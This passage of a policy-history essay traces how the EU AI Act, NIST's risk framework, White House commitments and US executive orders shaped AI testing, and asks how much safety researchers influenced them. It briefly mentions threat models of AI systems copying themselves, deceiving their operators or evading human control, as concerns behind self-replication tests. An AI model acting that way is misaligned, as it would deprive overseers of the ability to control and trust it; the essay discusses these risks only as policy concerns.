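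### Europe's product rules and NIST's advice

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and treated AI largely as a product safety issue. A company selling a system for a sensitive use, such as hiring or policing, would have to test it before sale against measures chosen in advance. It would also have to keep a technical file for regulators, register the system in a public database and report serious incidents. For an ordinary chatbot, the proposal required little more than telling people they were talking to a machine.

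Europe would have had rules on testing and documentation by the mid-2020s even if no frontier lab had published a system card. But most of them would not have covered a general-purpose model with no particular use, and officials would have seen much more of the documentation than the public would.

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) describes as voluntary. The framework advises organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, and to record the results. If a system poses catastrophic risks, it advises them to stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks.

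That advice resembles a scaling policy and came eight months before Anthropic published one, so the idea of stopping also existed outside the labs. But NIST set no capability thresholds and let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A company could therefore follow the framework without finding out whether its model was dangerous enough to justify stopping.

### Promises and orders from the White House

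In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, including biological and cyber risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). They also agreed to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

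CNAS (2023) pointed out that the promises about specific models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could keep selling an existing model without running any of the promised tests on it. No company promised to delay a model that did badly.

President Biden's executive order that October made some disclosure compulsory. Developers of the most powerful models had to report the models' training, ownership and red-team test results to the government, according to a summary by LegisTrack. The order set no pass mark for the tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

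Trump partly reversed himself after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026 he signed an order for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). An earlier document had proposed up to 90 days, but CIO Dive reported that technology executives and some of his advisers thought that was too long. The order does not require a licence or the government's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

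### What each pressure could have produced alone

| Pressure | Practice | Likely date | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing chatbots | Red-teaming; trials with a few users | 2017–2020 | Private tests for offensive replies |
| Business customers and insurers | Testing by outsiders; certificates | 2023–2026 | Checks for copying, leaks and wrong answers |
| Lawsuits | Tests for harm to users; age limits | 2025–2026 | Repairs after a known failure |
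| European law | Risk management; technical files | 2024–2027 | Duties that depend on a system's use |
| American government | Tests for hacking and help with weapons | 2023–2026 | Mostly voluntary, with results shared privately |

These dates are rough estimates that assume language models would have improved at the same pace. If the researchers who helped build GPT-3 brought ChatGPT forward by a year, they probably brought the lawsuits over chatbots forward too.

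None of the five would clearly have led a company to publish a rule for when it would stop training a model. NIST's advice comes closest, but companies were free to ignore it.

### Why rare disasters get less attention

Common failures leave evidence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 1,500 of every million people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many cases, a company can measure whether a new model responds better, and some families will sue if it responds badly. An AI catastrophe that has never happened gives a company no cases to measure and has no victims who could sue.

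Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and its model has two faults. The first costs the developer $10 million a year in compensation. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage. On average, the second fault does $1 billion of damage a year, a hundred times as much as the first. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so the second fault costs it an average of only $5 million a year. A developer that cared only about money would fix the first fault before the second.

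Customers have even less reason to want a promise to pause. A bank that runs its customer service on a model wants the next version on time, so a supplier that might stop work for months is a risk.

Governments can take a longer view, since they already regulate reactors and dangerous pathogens. Officials responsible for biological weapons or computer security would probably have asked how language models could help an attacker, even if no one at a lab had raised the question. They had less reason to ask whether a model might copy itself or deceive its operators, because no existing agency had dealt with a machine that did either.

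### Who was advising the governments?

Some of the government pressure came from people in or close to the early safety teams. In 2022, Jack Clark of Anthropic joined a national committee that advises the president on AI. That year, Dan Hendrycks, who later advised xAI, and three colleagues wrote recommendations on catastrophic risk for NIST while it was drafting its framework. Those recommendations may be one reason the framework covers such risks, but NIST also consulted many other people.

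The White House promises are also a doubtful case, because they included the kind of self-replication test that ARC had already run on GPT-4. Biden's order used a definition of red-teaming that closely matches the one in the 2020 report, and it counted the ability to evade human control among the dangers that could bring a model under the order. Neither document proves that Washington would have reached the same position on its own.

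The European proposal of 2021 is better evidence, because it followed the EU's existing approach to product safety and mostly left out general-purpose models. It was not perfectly independent, since Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was one of 52 members of an expert group whose work preceded it. But if he and others like him had had much influence, the proposal would probably have covered general-purpose systems from the start. The institute had to campaign for that after the proposal came out. China's rules on generative AI are another case with no obvious influence from safety researchers.

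Advisers to governments seem to have changed what officials worried about more than whether they acted. Rules that show little sign of the advisers' influence still required testing and records. Documents more closely linked to the advisers were more likely to mention catastrophic risk, self-replication or loss of control.

Trump's 2026 order is harder to classify. His administration had rejected Biden's reporting rule as too burdensome, so it was hardly following the safety community's advice. It acted because a model had become very good at hacking, but it learned this partly from Anthropic, which announced what Mythos could do and kept it from general sale. Without such a warning, the government would probably have acted later, perhaps only after a serious attack.
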